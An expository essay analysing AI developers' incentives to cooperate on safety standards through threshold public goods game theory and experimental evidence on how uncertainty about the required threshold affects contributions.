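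Alberti and Cartwright tested whether groups do better when their members have more money to contribute. They put 120 students into groups of five, which played for 25 rounds with refunds. Groups succeeded more often when their members had either a lot of money relative to the threshold or very little. They did worst in between, when members had to give up a substantial amount but no single person's contribution was critical. If developers behave similarly, a standard that requires nearly everything from everyone might be easier to reach than one that requires somewhat less, because no developer could expect the others to make up for its shortfall. However, the students took home about £10.70 on average and weren't competing for customers.

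*The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (List and Lucking-Reiley, 2002) reports a field experiment with higher stakes, in which a university sent fundraising letters to 3,000 households. The share of the goal that the university had already secured ranged from 10% to 67% across the letters. Going from the lowest share to the highest increased contributions nearly sixfold. A refund promise raised contributions by only 20%, mainly through larger gifts.

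If three developers are required, two committed developers would also be 67% of the goal. The remaining developers would then need only one more contributor, and withholding by all of them would no longer be stable, since any of them could contribute 1 to get 3. But AI companies could lose business to one another by contributing, unlike households giving to a university, so the effect may well be weaker among them.

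### Totals, weakest links and best shots

A standard may require more or fewer than three contributors. A weakest-link standard, as in Polborn's 2025 model, requires every developer to comply, while a best-shot good needs only one developer's work to benefit everyone. The table below compares these two cases with the three-of-five standard and the original example, which had no threshold. In the three threshold cases, contributing costs 1 and success is worth 3 to each developer.

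| How contributions add up | Closest game | Stable outcomes | Contribute if each rival's chance of contributing is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, no threshold | Prisoner's Dilemma | Nobody contributes | Never high or low enough |
| Total, three of five needed | Stag hunt at low trust, chicken at high trust | Three contribute, or nobody | Between 38% and 62% |
| Weakest link, all five needed | Stag hunt | All contribute, or nobody | Above 76% |
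| Best shot, one of five needed | Chicken | One contributes | Below 24% |

The percentages in the last two rows follow from the same rule. In the weakest-link case, a developer is pivotal only if all four rivals contribute, and the chance of that exceeds one third when each rival is more than 76% likely to contribute. In the best-shot case, a developer is pivotal only if no rival contributes.

A best-shot good needs only one volunteer, but if nobody knows who that will be, each developer contributes with a probability of only 24% in equilibrium, and about a quarter of the time nobody contributes. The failure rate is only slightly higher, at 28%, when the standard needs three contributors.

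Security at AI companies looks most like a weakest link. If five companies have models of similar capability, a thief can choose the company with the worst defences, so excellent security at the other four doesn't prevent the theft. If attackers instead picked their targets at random, each company's defences would reduce the overall risk a little, and the companies would be closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma in the first row. Security also has a large private return because it keeps a company's models from competitors, so companies have a reason to invest even if they expect a rival to be careless.

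Published safety research is closer to a best shot. If one developer finds a reliable way to detect deception in AI models and publishes it, the others gain little by discovering it again, so each may wait for someone else to do the work. This applies to any single discovery, but safety research covers many separate problems, so a second research team will usually add something. Developers also have to apply what others publish, and this can become a weakest-link problem if a careless developer fails to do so.

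Testing can fit either description, depending on its purpose. A developer that checks whether its own model can help someone make a biological weapon learns little about its rivals' models, any of which could cause the disaster. Every developer therefore has to run this check. But if a common training method produces the same flaw in every model, one developer's tests could reveal it for all of them.

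An agreement that covers security, research and testing therefore puts the same companies in several games at once. If a developer becomes more confident that its rivals will keep their promises, it has more reason to protect its own models, since the effort is less likely to be wasted. But it has less reason to fund research that it expects the others to publish.

### A model in which cooperation spreads by imitation

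So far, each developer has worked out its best choice from what it expects the others to do. LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, instead assume that people copy whatever seems to be working. They wanted to know when voluntary AI ethics guidelines might catch on, given that dozens had appeared and seemed to have little effect.

Their model has a population of 100, which they interpret as AI researchers, sorted at random into groups of up to 20. Everyone starts with an endowment of 1. Cooperators follow the guidelines at a cost *c*, and defectors ignore them for free. A group succeeds if its share of cooperators reaches a fixed threshold, *p*\*. If it fails, there is a probability *r* that every member loses a fraction *m* of the endowment. A member's expected payoff is then:

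| | Group succeeds | Group fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 1 − *c* | 1 − *rm* − *c* |
| **Defector** | 1 | 1 − *rm* |

This is the five-developer game on a different scale, with groups of five, a threshold of 60%, a cost of 0.1 and an expected loss of 0.3.

The population then changes by imitation. The model repeatedly picks two people at random, and the first is more likely to copy the second if the second's strategy has been earning more. Some people also switch at random, which represents mistakes or experimentation. Over time, the population behaves in one of four ways. Sometimes defection takes over, and in rare cases cooperation does. In between, universal defection and a mixture of cooperators and defectors are both stable, and the population may spend most of its time near either one.

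Lower costs and a higher expected loss from failure both favour cooperation. Only the product *rm* matters, so a 10% chance of losing everything has the same effect as the certain loss of a tenth. Because these are perceived risks, a developer that thinks disaster is unlikely will behave like a defector even if it is mistaken. LaCroix and Mohseni therefore stress the importance of estimating the risks accurately, and add that overstating them may do less harm than understating them.

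Cooperation is also more likely when the threshold is lower, provided it is above zero, and when groups are smaller. In a group of one, a cooperator guarantees success. When groups are very large, one person hardly affects the result, and every group has roughly the same mix of cooperators and defectors. Defectors are then about as likely as cooperators to be in a successful group, and they keep what they would have contributed. LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommend aiming agreements at small, decentralised groups, such as individual laboratories, and letting people choose whether to join. They also warn against combining many demands in one document. If a developer were 80% likely to accept each of three unrelated requirements, it would be only 51% likely to accept all three.

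The advice about small groups depends on the model's assumption that a group that reaches its threshold is safe, whatever happens in the other groups. This assumption suits workplace norms better than catastrophes, because a laboratory whose staff all follow a good testing policy is not protected from a disaster at another laboratory. If safety across the industry depends on the least careful developer, dividing the industry into small groups makes agreement within each group easier but doesn't reduce the number of developers that have to comply.

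The model's fixed threshold leaves out other difficulties. A group that falls one cooperator short does no better than a group with none. Each person either cooperates or defects, so nobody does half of what the guidelines require. LaCroix and Mohseni also assume that people who say they will cooperate actually do, though they note that such promises can be dishonest. With a guideline as vague as "robust internal controls", a developer could do very little, sincerely call it cooperation, and be counted towards the threshold.

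## When the threshold could lie anywhere in a range

The five developers knew that three of them had to contribute. In the simplest form of threshold uncertainty, they know only that the required number lies in a range and that every number in the range is equally likely.

Let *w* be the width of the range, the number of levels at which the threshold might lie. Meeting the standard is worth *V* to each of *n* developers, and a contribution costs its maker *c*. A contribution that brings the total to a level inside the range is pivotal only if the threshold lies at exactly that level, which has probability 1/*w*. The contribution therefore adds *V*/*w* to the expected benefit of each developer, including its maker, for a group total of *nV*/*w*.

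A developer does better by contributing only if *V*/*w* is greater than *c*, which means the range must be narrower than a critical width of *V*/*c*. Between the critical width and *n* times that width, withholding dominates, even though each contribution inside the range is worth more to the group than it costs. If the range is wider still, the group no longer gains from contributions.

### From four contributors to none

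In the earlier example, *V* was 3 and *c* was 1, so the critical width is 3. If the threshold is equally likely to be 3 or 4, the range is narrower than that, and four contributors is a stable outcome. A contributor that stopped would save 1, but the chance of meeting the standard would fall from 100% to 50%, lowering its expected benefit by 1.5. The fifth developer has no reason to join, since four contributions are always enough. Three contributors would not be stable, because either of the other two developers could give up 1 to gain an expected 1.5. A little uncertainty therefore leads to one more contribution than a known threshold of 3 would.

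If the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 5, each contribution raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points and returns only 0.6 to the developer who makes it. Withholding is then better by 0.4 whatever the others do, so even a sharp threshold gives developers no incentive to contribute. The payoffs are the same as in the original five-developer game, which had no threshold and in which every contribution did a little good.

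If the standard is instead worth 6 to each developer and the range stays at 1 to 5, a contribution returns 1.2. Each developer then comes out ahead by contributing, whatever the others do, so none of them has to trust the rest. All five contribute, two more than would if the threshold were known to be three.

| Possible thresholds | Return if *V* = 3 | Stable totals | Return if *V* = 6 | Stable totals |
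|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 or 0 | 6 | 3 or 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 1.5 | 4 or 0 | 3 | 4 or 0 |
| 2 to 4 | 1 | 4, 3, 2 or 0 | 2 | 4 or 0 |
| 2 to 5 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.5 | 5 or 0 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 5 |

In the third row, where *V* is 3, the return equals the cost, so developers are indifferent to contributing inside the range. If the range is any wider, contributions collapse. When *V* is 6, the critical width is also 6, and five developers can't contribute enough to cover a range that wide.

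If all five developers contribute and the threshold turns out to be 3, two contributions were unnecessary and lower the group's total payoff to 25. The total would have been 27 if the developers had known the threshold and settled on three contributors.

But the developers might not have settled on three contributors. If nobody has a fixed role and each developer contributes with the same probability, a known threshold of 3 leads to a mixed equilibrium in which each contributes 79% of the time. The group then meets the standard 93% of the time, and the average payoff is about 4.8. When the threshold could be anywhere from 1 to 5, the group always meets the standard and everyone gets 5. So research that established the required level would leave these developers slightly worse off unless they could also agree on who should contribute.

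### Why spreading the odds can work either way

Nitzan and Romano (1990), in *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*, showed that uncertainty about the threshold can prevent the efficient outcome that is possible when the threshold is known. With enough uncertainty, the group provides too little in every equilibrium. For some distributions of the threshold, this happens with arbitrarily little uncertainty.

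Even a little uncertainty about the threshold could lead developers to contribute too little. Suppose they can contribute any amount, and the threshold's likely location follows a narrow bell curve. A developer gains from contributing slightly more only where the curve is higher than *c*/*V*. However narrow the curve is, part of its upper tail is below that height but still high enough for a larger contribution to benefit the group as a whole. Developers don't contribute enough to cover that part, so they may fall short of the threshold when the group would have preferred to contribute more.

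Suleiman's *Provision of step-level public goods under uncertainty* (1997) also treats the threshold as random and works out the case in which every level is equally likely. It compares three models of how people decide: subjective expected value, cooperative and strategic. The cooperative model corresponds roughly to comparing *nV*/*w* with *c*, as a group would, and the strategic model to comparing *V*/*w* with *c*, as a self-interested developer would.

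McBride (2006), in *Discrete public goods under threshold uncertainty*, explained why a wider spread of possible thresholds can raise or lower contributions. If the good is valuable enough, greater uncertainty raises contributions for a large class of distributions. Otherwise it may lower them. A wider spread moves probability from the middle of the range to the ends, so a contribution becomes more likely to be pivotal near the top of the range and less likely near the middle. People will contribute to a valuable good even if their chance of being pivotal is small, so the extra probability at the top is enough for them to keep contributing. If the good is less valuable, they need a larger chance, and they may not have one at any point in the range after the probability in the middle has fallen.

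The five-developer example shows both effects, and how much the main result depends on equal odds. Suppose the threshold is still from 1 to 5, but the probabilities are 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. With *V* at 3, a developer needs at least a one-in-three chance of being pivotal. Only the third contribution offers that, so three contributors is stable, and they meet the standard 70% of the time. If the odds are flattened to 20% each, three contributors is no longer stable and no one contributes. With *V* at 6, a one-in-six chance is enough, so the peaked odds support four contributors and the flat odds support five.

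The width of the range is thus a good guide only when the odds are roughly even. Two standards might each require anywhere from one to five contributions, but if most people expect one of them to require three, its developers have a target. McBride's 2004 working paper shows that a shortfall occurs when the chance of another contribution being pivotal is between *c*/*nV* and *c*/*V*, because the contribution is then worth making for the group but not for any individual. For the five developers with *V* at 3, that range is between one in fifteen and one in three.

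### Partial contributions and refunds

Developers can make partial contributions. McBride argues in a working paper that if people can divide their contributions finely enough, they will cover the whole range, because a sufficiently small contribution requires so little that it is worth making. That is hard to reconcile with Nitzan and Romano's finding of underprovision. A smaller contribution is also less likely to be decisive. If a full contribution requires 1 unit and returns 0.6, half of one requires 0.5 and returns 0.3, which is still a loss.

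Dividing contributions does help if some parts of the work cost less than others. A developer that gets back 0.6 for each unit of safety will do only the work that costs less than 0.6 per unit. For example, a company might run automated tests that take a weekend but not hire outside specialists for three months. If the required level is unclear, everyone would then contribute partially, which a count of "contributors" could easily miss.

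Refunds can also make withholding a contribution less attractive. Suppose that *V* is 3, the threshold is anywhere from 1 to 5, and contributors get their money back if the group falls short. A lone contributor has a 20% chance of gaining 2 and risks nothing. Two developers would contribute and a third would be indifferent, whereas without refunds none would contribute. *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2010) studies refunds when only each player knows how much the good is worth to it. It finds conditions under which there is exactly one equilibrium, and very simple strategies when the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in its range.

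Differences in value matter without refunds too, because every developer has its own critical width. Suppose three of the five developers fear a disaster enough to value the standard at 6, while the other two value it at 3. If the threshold could be anywhere from 1 to 5, the first three contribute and the other two withhold, regardless of what anyone else does, so the group meets the standard 60% of the time. Arguments about how much testing is enough would not change that rate much, but evidence that persuaded the other two to take the danger more seriously could.

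The main result also assumes that the value of the standard stays fixed as developers contribute, but that value may fall if a disaster would destroy whatever they have left. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, analyse a game in which six players have €40 each and lose 90% of what they have kept if the group misses the threshold. When the players know that the threshold is €120, the group does best to contribute exactly that. When the threshold is equally likely to be any of thirteen levels from €0 to €240, the best total for the group falls to €100, because players who have given most of their money away have little left to protect. Self-interested players would contribute even less, with equilibrium totals of €0, €20 or €40.

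### How a coordination game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) combines a threshold with rising costs. In its main numerical example, twenty countries decide how far to cut their emissions. Each unit cut is worth 1 to every country because it slows ordinary warming, and cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2. If the total cut falls short of a threshold, every country also suffers a catastrophic loss of *X*.

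Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 600, so that each country has to cut 30 units. As a group, the countries should do this if *X* is at least 50. A single country, however, could cut only 1 unit, the amount it would choose if there were no catastrophe to avoid. It would save 449.5 in costs and give up 29 in benefits from slower warming, so it will keep to 30 only if *X* is at least the difference, or about 421. Above that figure, Barrett argues, a treaty only has to help countries coordinate, because the prospect of catastrophe deters each country from cutting less if the others do their part.

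An uncertain threshold usually removes this enforcement. A country that cuts slightly less than it promised then makes a catastrophe only slightly more likely, rather than certain. Barrett concludes that uncertainty about the threshold is very likely to turn the coordination game into a Prisoner's Dilemma. This uncertainty can make the countries want to cut more as a group, yet lead them to cut less.

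Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect in his model. As long as the threshold is known, countries can use the expected loss in place of *X*. If AI developers are in a similar position, establishing how much caution would prevent a disaster could reduce free riding far more than establishing exactly how bad the disaster would be, which might do little unless it changed the loss they expect.

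It is less clear how much uncertainty it takes to break up coordination. Barrett calculates that if the threshold could be anywhere from 590 to 610, the loss needed for countries to coordinate on eliminating the danger rises from 421 to 8,703, while the loss that would make eliminating it worthwhile for the group rises only from 50 to 55.

Barrett's figure of 8,703 seems too high for the game he describes. To eliminate the danger, each country has to cut 30.5 units. If the others do so, cutting the last unit costs a country about 30.5 and gains it 1 from slower warming and *X*/20 from the lower chance of catastrophe. It therefore has reason to cut the full 30.5 units once *X* passes 590. Cutting only 1 unit would already leave it worse off than the full cut once *X* passes about 435. For a range of 550 to 650, the same calculation gives 3,150, whereas Barrett gives 9,923.

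On these figures, Barrett is right about the direction of the effect, but the damage is modest when the range is narrow and grows as the range widens. That agrees better with his later work with Astrid Dannenberg, which describes a dividing line of the same kind as the critical width. Collective action is expected to succeed when uncertainty is below that line and to fail when it is above.

### How rivalry narrows the critical width

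The critical width depends on everything a developer gives up by contributing, including business it loses to competitors. In the earlier rivalry example, each contributor lost 0.8 in business to the other four developers, which raised its cost from 1 to 1.8. With *V* at 3, this lowers the critical width from 3 to about 1.7. Three contributors would still be stable if everyone knew the threshold was 3, since a pivotal contribution returns 3. But if the threshold could be 3 or 4, the return falls to 1.5, which is less than the cost of 1.8, so withholding dominates.

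The change is larger when the standard is worth 6. Rivalry lowers the critical width from 6 to about 3.3, so a range of 1 to 5 is now too wide. Withholding replaces contributing as the best choice whatever the others do, even though everyone would still get 5 if all contributed.

Rivalry and an unclear threshold can therefore combine to make developers contribute too little, even if neither would do so alone. These developers could accept the competitive disadvantage of contributing if they knew the threshold, and they would respond to an unclear threshold by contributing more if there were no such disadvantage. This may be the most relevant case for leading AI companies, which face both problems.

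Private returns have the opposite effect. If customers or insurers repaid half the original cost of a contribution, *c* would fall to 0.5 and, with *V* at 3, the critical width would double to 6.

### Caution and ambiguity

So far, the developers have cared only about their average payoff. McBride's working paper considers developers who dislike risk. They worry less about making a redundant contribution, since they would have the good anyway, and more about contributing to an effort that fails, since they would get nothing in return.

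Suppose a small developer has only 1 unit in reserve, which it would have to spend to contribute, and values any final amount by its square root, a common way of representing caution. The standard is worth 6, and the threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5. If nobody else contributes, contributing gives the developer a 20% chance of ending up with 6. It values that chance at 0.49, and keeping its reserve at 1. If all four others contribute, it values contributing at 2.45 and withholding at 2.32. A developer that cared only about its average payoff would contribute in both cases. The cautious one contributes only if it expects all the others to, so it faces a stag hunt.

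Under ambiguity, developers don't know how likely each possible threshold is. *Public goods game with ambiguous threshold* (Kishishita and Ozaki, 2020) studies this using Choquet expected utility, a theory in which the weights people give to separate possibilities can add up to less than one, reflecting doubt about the odds. It shows that ambiguity about the threshold reduces cooperation, according to the summary in *Sharing Information and Threshold Ambiguity in Public Bads Prevention* (Tawhidul, Tanaka and Kotani, 2025).

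Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues (2022) make a more optimistic prediction in *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments*. They assume that people judge each option by the worst odds they consider possible. In their game, five people can pay to protect their money from a thief, without knowing how much protection they need or how well it will work. They predict the largest contributions when the odds are ambiguous for both. If the odds are ambiguous only for the amount needed, contributions should be more polarised, but their average could be higher or lower than with known odds.

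A small change to the five-developer game shows how pessimism could produce either result. Suppose the threshold can be anywhere from 1 to 5, and each developer puts 70% weight on the equal-odds calculation and 30% on the worst case, in which all five contributions are necessary. Each of the first four contributions is now worth 30% less than before, because it achieves nothing in the worst case. The fifth is worth much more, because it meets the threshold even in the worst case.

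| | Return with equal odds | First four contributions under ambiguity | Fifth contribution under ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***V* = 3** | 0.6 | 0.42 | 1.32 |
| ***V* = 6** | 1.2 | 0.84 | 2.64 |

With a cost of 1, both rows become stag hunts. Ambiguity makes it possible for all five developers to contribute when *V* is 3 and for none to contribute when *V* is 6, both of which equal odds ruled out. Whether ambiguity helps or hurts then depends on how far the developers trust each other.

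Developers may also be unsure what their rivals will do, and pessimism about that can have a different effect. *Ambiguity and Public Good Provision in Large Societies* (Bailey, Eichberger and Kelsey, 2004) finds that uncertainty may reduce free riding in large groups. Brañas-Garza and colleagues write that, in public goods games without a threshold, the usual reasoning is that people who fear others will give little give more themselves. That reasoning suits a best-shot good such as published research, but not a weakest-link good such as security.

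Delaying a release is like taking less from a shared fishery or aquifer that will collapse if people take too much. *Experimental evidence of common pool resource use in the presence of uncertainty* (Ahsanuzzaman, Palm-Forster and Suter, 2022) predicts that people who dislike ambiguity will take less from such resources, because they give more weight to the possibility that the resource is fragile.

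Pessimism about the required level encourages contributions only if the developers could together reach the top of the range. If the threshold might be 6 or more, even five contributions would fall short in the worst case, so ambiguity only reduces the return on each of them. Developers trying to contain a new kind of model could easily be in this position, since they may not know whether any safeguards they can build would be enough.

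## What experiments with unclear thresholds have found

Barrett's climate model implies that countries can coordinate if they know where a catastrophic threshold lies, but will usually be back in a Prisoner's Dilemma if they don't. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played for money, and the game didn't mention the climate, so it could also represent other shared dangers.

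The students played in groups of ten. Each student had ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each, and chose how many to put into a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Before choosing, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

In one version, everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips. If all ten students contributed 15 chips, each finished with €12.50, and if nobody contributed, each finished €4 down (a separate €20 covered any losses). In another version, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 with equal odds, and a computerised spinning wheel picked it after the students had contributed. The group then did best by contributing all 200 chips, which removed the danger and left each student with €10. But contributing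 an expensive chip cost a student €1 and returned only €0.20 to that student, with €0.05 coming from the pool and €0.15 from lowering the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, while the group as a whole got back €2.

When students knew the threshold, eight of the ten groups reached it, and the average total was 150.9 chips. In each of the two groups that fell short, a single player gave far less than pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, the average total was 77.2 chips, below the lowest possible threshold. Nine of the ten groups were certain to lose the money, and the tenth had a 7% chance of keeping it.

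Barrett and Dannenberg also made the size of the loss uncertain, at anywhere from €10 to €20. This did no harm when the threshold was known, as all ten groups succeeded and gave 155.5 chips on average. The average fell to 79.9 when the threshold was uncertain too. As Barrett's model predicted, groups had trouble only when they didn't know the threshold.

### How narrow the range has to be

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, added three narrower ranges to the same game and tested each with ten groups of ten students. An expensive chip costs €1 and pays its owner €0.05 whatever happens, so its net cost is €0.95 and the critical width is 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Groups should therefore be able to coordinate when the range is 10 chips wide, but not when it is 20.

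| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average total proposed | Average total pledged | Average total given | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 158 | 151 | 154 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 161 | 151 | 117 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 163 | 154 | 113 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 18% |

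Contributions dropped where theory predicted they would. In the 145-to-155 version, the six groups that weren't certain to avoid the loss still had a 30% to 80% chance of avoiding it. They achieved these odds even though 155 chips don't divide evenly among ten people, so some had to give more than others to reach that total. In the 140-to-160 version, the group that gave the most contributed 139 chips, so it had no chance of avoiding the loss.

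This is good evidence that a small increase in uncertainty can have a large effect, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A drop between widths of 10 and 20 would fit a critical width of 12 or 18 just as well as one of 15.8. The formula also implies that groups should tolerate a wider range when the loss is larger. If the loss were €30, for example, the critical width would be about 31.6, so groups facing a range of 140 to 160 should succeed. Barrett and Dannenberg kept the loss at €15, so they didn't test this.

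Beyond the critical width, the theory predicts that self-interested players will give nothing, but groups gave between 77 and 117 chips on average. This is partly because a student could give all ten cheap chips for €1. In the widest range, 36% of students gave exactly ten chips and 30% gave none. Contributions also kept falling as the range widened from 30 to 100, although the theory predicts zero in both cases.

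The collapse does not always occur. In a later experiment in Vienna with a similar game, groups facing a range of 100 to 200 had a 50% chance of avoiding the loss on average, while 60% of groups succeeded when they knew the threshold. The Vienna students mostly kept their pledges. They had no practice rounds, whereas the Magdeburg students had played five and may have learned from them to distrust each other. Expensive chips also cost half as much in Vienna, which raises the critical width to about 33, but the range was 100 wide, still far too wide for the theory to explain the result.

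In a weakest-link version of the same experiment, every player had to reach the threshold individually. An uncertain threshold cut the average chance of success from 90% to 15%, because the other players couldn't make up for one who gave too little. If security at AI companies works like a weakest link, uncertainty about how much security is enough could be especially harmful.

### When the range narrows partway through

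AI developers may start with a very wide range of possible values for the required safety level, which research later narrows. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, studied this kind of narrowing with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. They used the game in which six players start with $40 each and lose 90% of what they have kept if the group misses the threshold. Players could give $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others were initially told only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the groups that had been given the range unexpectedly learned that it was narrower.

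| What players knew | Average total given | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

Hurlstone and colleagues found that removing 70% of the uncertainty had no clear effect on contributions. Groups given the narrowest range, which removed 90% of it, contributed significantly more in the second half than groups whose range never changed. The improvement in their chance of success was not statistically significant, possibly because there were only ten groups of each kind. Just two of the ten groups with the narrowest range gave the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although this required only $22 from each player.

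Groups told that the threshold was between $84 and $156 gave slightly more than those told nothing new, but were no more likely to reach it. A total of $100 would meet 42% of the thresholds between $0 and $240, but only 22% of those between $84 and $156. Better information can therefore show a group that its current contributions are less likely to be enough than it thought, while still leaving the range too wide for players to coordinate.

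Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that self-interested players would give about $99 after the wider warning and $125 after the narrower one, close to what the groups gave. The same calculation predicts only $11 when the range stays at $0 to $240, but those groups gave $101.

### When the good is more valuable

Students at the University of California, Los Angeles, have played almost the same game as the five invented developers in the earlier examples. McBride (2010), in *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games*, put them in groups of five and gave each student one token to keep or spend. If enough members spent their tokens, everyone received a good worth 3 tokens in some sessions and 6 in others. The threshold was exactly 3, anywhere from 2 to 4, or anywhere from 1 to 5. As with the five developers, a wider range should raise contributions if the good is worth 6 and lower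 them if it is worth 3.

In McBride's experiments, which ran for up to 30 rounds, contributions often rose with uncertainty about the threshold when the good was worth 6 and fell when it was worth 3. This pattern did not appear in every version, and McBride found "only limited verification" of it.

He also paid students for accurately predicting how many others in their group would contribute. From these predictions, he worked out how likely each student thought it was that their own token would be pivotal. Students contributed more often when they thought this was more likely, though they didn't consistently follow the rule that would have maximised their expected earnings. People seem to take into account whether their contribution will matter, but less precisely than the theory assumes.

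Barrett and Dannenberg reviewed twelve earlier experiments, most of which found that uncertainty made people less cooperative. The effect was usually clear only when the range of possible thresholds became much wider. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (2011), Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues mention one experiment in which moderate uncertainty helped and another, by Suleiman and colleagues, in which uncertainty helped when the average threshold was high. Barrett and Dannenberg, however, list the Suleiman experiment as finding a benefit when the average threshold was low.

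### When players don't know the odds

In all the experiments described so far, players with an uncertain threshold knew how likely each possible level was. Dannenberg and colleagues compared this with ambiguity, where players don't know those probabilities, using the ten-round game that Hurlstone and colleagues later used. Their 180 students played in groups of six, with ten groups for each version.

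To make the threshold ambiguous, the experimenters asked a student who didn't know the purpose to distribute 52 balls among the thirteen possible thresholds, from €0 to €240. After the game, a volunteer drew one ball to set the threshold. Neither the players nor the experimenters knew the odds during play, which matters because people may react differently to ambiguity if they think someone else in the room knows more than they do.

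| What players knew | Average total given | Lowest and highest totals | Groups giving at least €100 | Groups giving at least €120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of €120 | €121 | €120 and €126 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Equal odds for each threshold | €101 | €58 and €122 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Possible thresholds but no odds | €83 | €26 and €118 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and groups gave least under ambiguity. But free riding may not explain the whole decline in giving. With equal odds, the average group gave almost exactly the €100 that was best for the group, and far more than purely self-interested players would have given.

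The further fall to €83 is more worrying but less certain, because the gap between known and unknown odds was not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for the groups' proposals and first-round contributions. The 2011 version of the paper included two more treatments in which thresholds near €120 were the most likely, and one of these added some ambiguity. Dannenberg and colleagues reported that contributions were particularly low and erratic in both ambiguous treatments.

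Ahsanuzzaman and colleagues found no extra harm from not knowing the odds when they tested their prediction about shared resources. In their experiment, 318 American students, in groups of six, claimed tokens from a common account and earned nothing in any round in which their group's claims exceeded a limit. When players knew that the limit was 100 tokens, groups exceeded it 23% of the time. When the limit could be 50, 100 or 150, groups exceeded it 62% of the time if players knew the odds and 55% if they didn't, a difference that was not significant. Contrary to the prediction, students who disliked ambiguity did not generally claim fewer tokens.

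A third experiment found that more ambiguity can be better than less. Tawhidul and colleagues had 400 Japanese students play a game in groups of five. Contributing cost 60 points, and each member received 185 points if the group succeeded. The critical width is therefore about 3.1, almost the same as for the five developers when the standard is worth 3. Some groups knew that they needed three contributors. Others knew only that the required number was between two and four, or between one and five.

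| Contributors needed | Share of choices to contribute | Share of groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 37% |
| 2 to 4, odds unknown | 32% | 27% |
| 1 to 5, odds unknown | 44% | 47% |

If students had treated every level as equally likely, they should have been able to coordinate in the second case and given up in the third, but they did the opposite. Tawhidul and colleagues suggest that students wanted to avoid the regret of withholding when a single contribution would have been enough, which could happen only in the widest range. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. If it is right, it would matter most for work that one developer might be able to do for everyone, such as a safety discovery.

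### Overestimating what a shared resource can bear

In some earlier experiments, players took too much from a shared resource partly because they misjudged its size. The less they knew about the size, the larger they thought the resource was. One explanation is that people confuse a wide spread with a high average, so a pool that could hold anywhere from 0 to 1,000 units seems bigger than one that holds exactly 500. Other researchers have blamed optimism or self-interest.

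An AI developer would make the same kind of mistake if it overestimated how much risk the industry could take before a disaster. It would then underestimate how much safety work was needed and might withhold contributions without meaning to exploit anyone.

But groups can fail even when players estimate the threshold correctly. Barrett and Dannenberg asked players to guess the threshold before the wheel picked it. In every version with an uncertain threshold, the average guess was between 149 and 151, almost exactly the true average of 150, yet players still gave too little.

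### Promises and first moves

In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, the average pledge rose slightly as the range of possible thresholds widened, while the average contribution fell by half. With the widest range, students pledged an average of 15.8 chips each and gave 7.7. Hurlstone and colleagues found a similar gap between pledges and contributions when the range stayed wide, but not when players knew the threshold or received the narrowest range.

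Players seem to have used their pledges differently depending on what they knew about the threshold. When they knew it, 71% said they had pledged mainly to show what they intended to do or to build trust, and 17% to get others to contribute. When it could fall anywhere in the widest range, 24% gave the first reason and 66% the second. The share who trusted the others "very much" to keep their word fell from 47% to 10%. If AI developers behaved the same way, they would trust each other's safety pledges least when nobody knows how much safety is enough.

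A known threshold also helped groups recover from low pledges. If the pledges totaled less than 150 chips, players gave more than they had promised in order to close the gap. When the threshold could be anywhere from 145 to 155, some players responded to low pledges by giving more, but others gave less.

In the ten-round game, Dannenberg and colleagues found that under ambiguity, a group's first-round contributions correlated strongly with its later ones (0.78), but its first proposals had no significant link to what it gave after the first round. The group that gave the most under ambiguity contributed €14 in the first round and €118 in total, while the group that gave the least contributed €6 and €26. Across the groups with an uncertain threshold, each extra euro in the first round was associated with about €5.65 more over the other nine rounds.

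This doesn't prove that a strong start causes later cooperation, since generous people would probably give a lot in every round. To test this, an experimenter would have to make randomly chosen players start high. But the players' own accounts suggest some effect. Under ambiguity, 40% said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 3% when the threshold was known. Successful groups also tended to share the cost equally at the start, most often with all six members giving €2. AI developers might therefore do more to persuade rivals by spending early and visibly than by making an ambitious pledge.

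Conversation can also help. When Ahsanuzzaman and colleagues let groups exchange text messages for 90 seconds before each round, the share that took too much fell from 62% to 45% with known odds, and from 55% to 36% with unknown odds.

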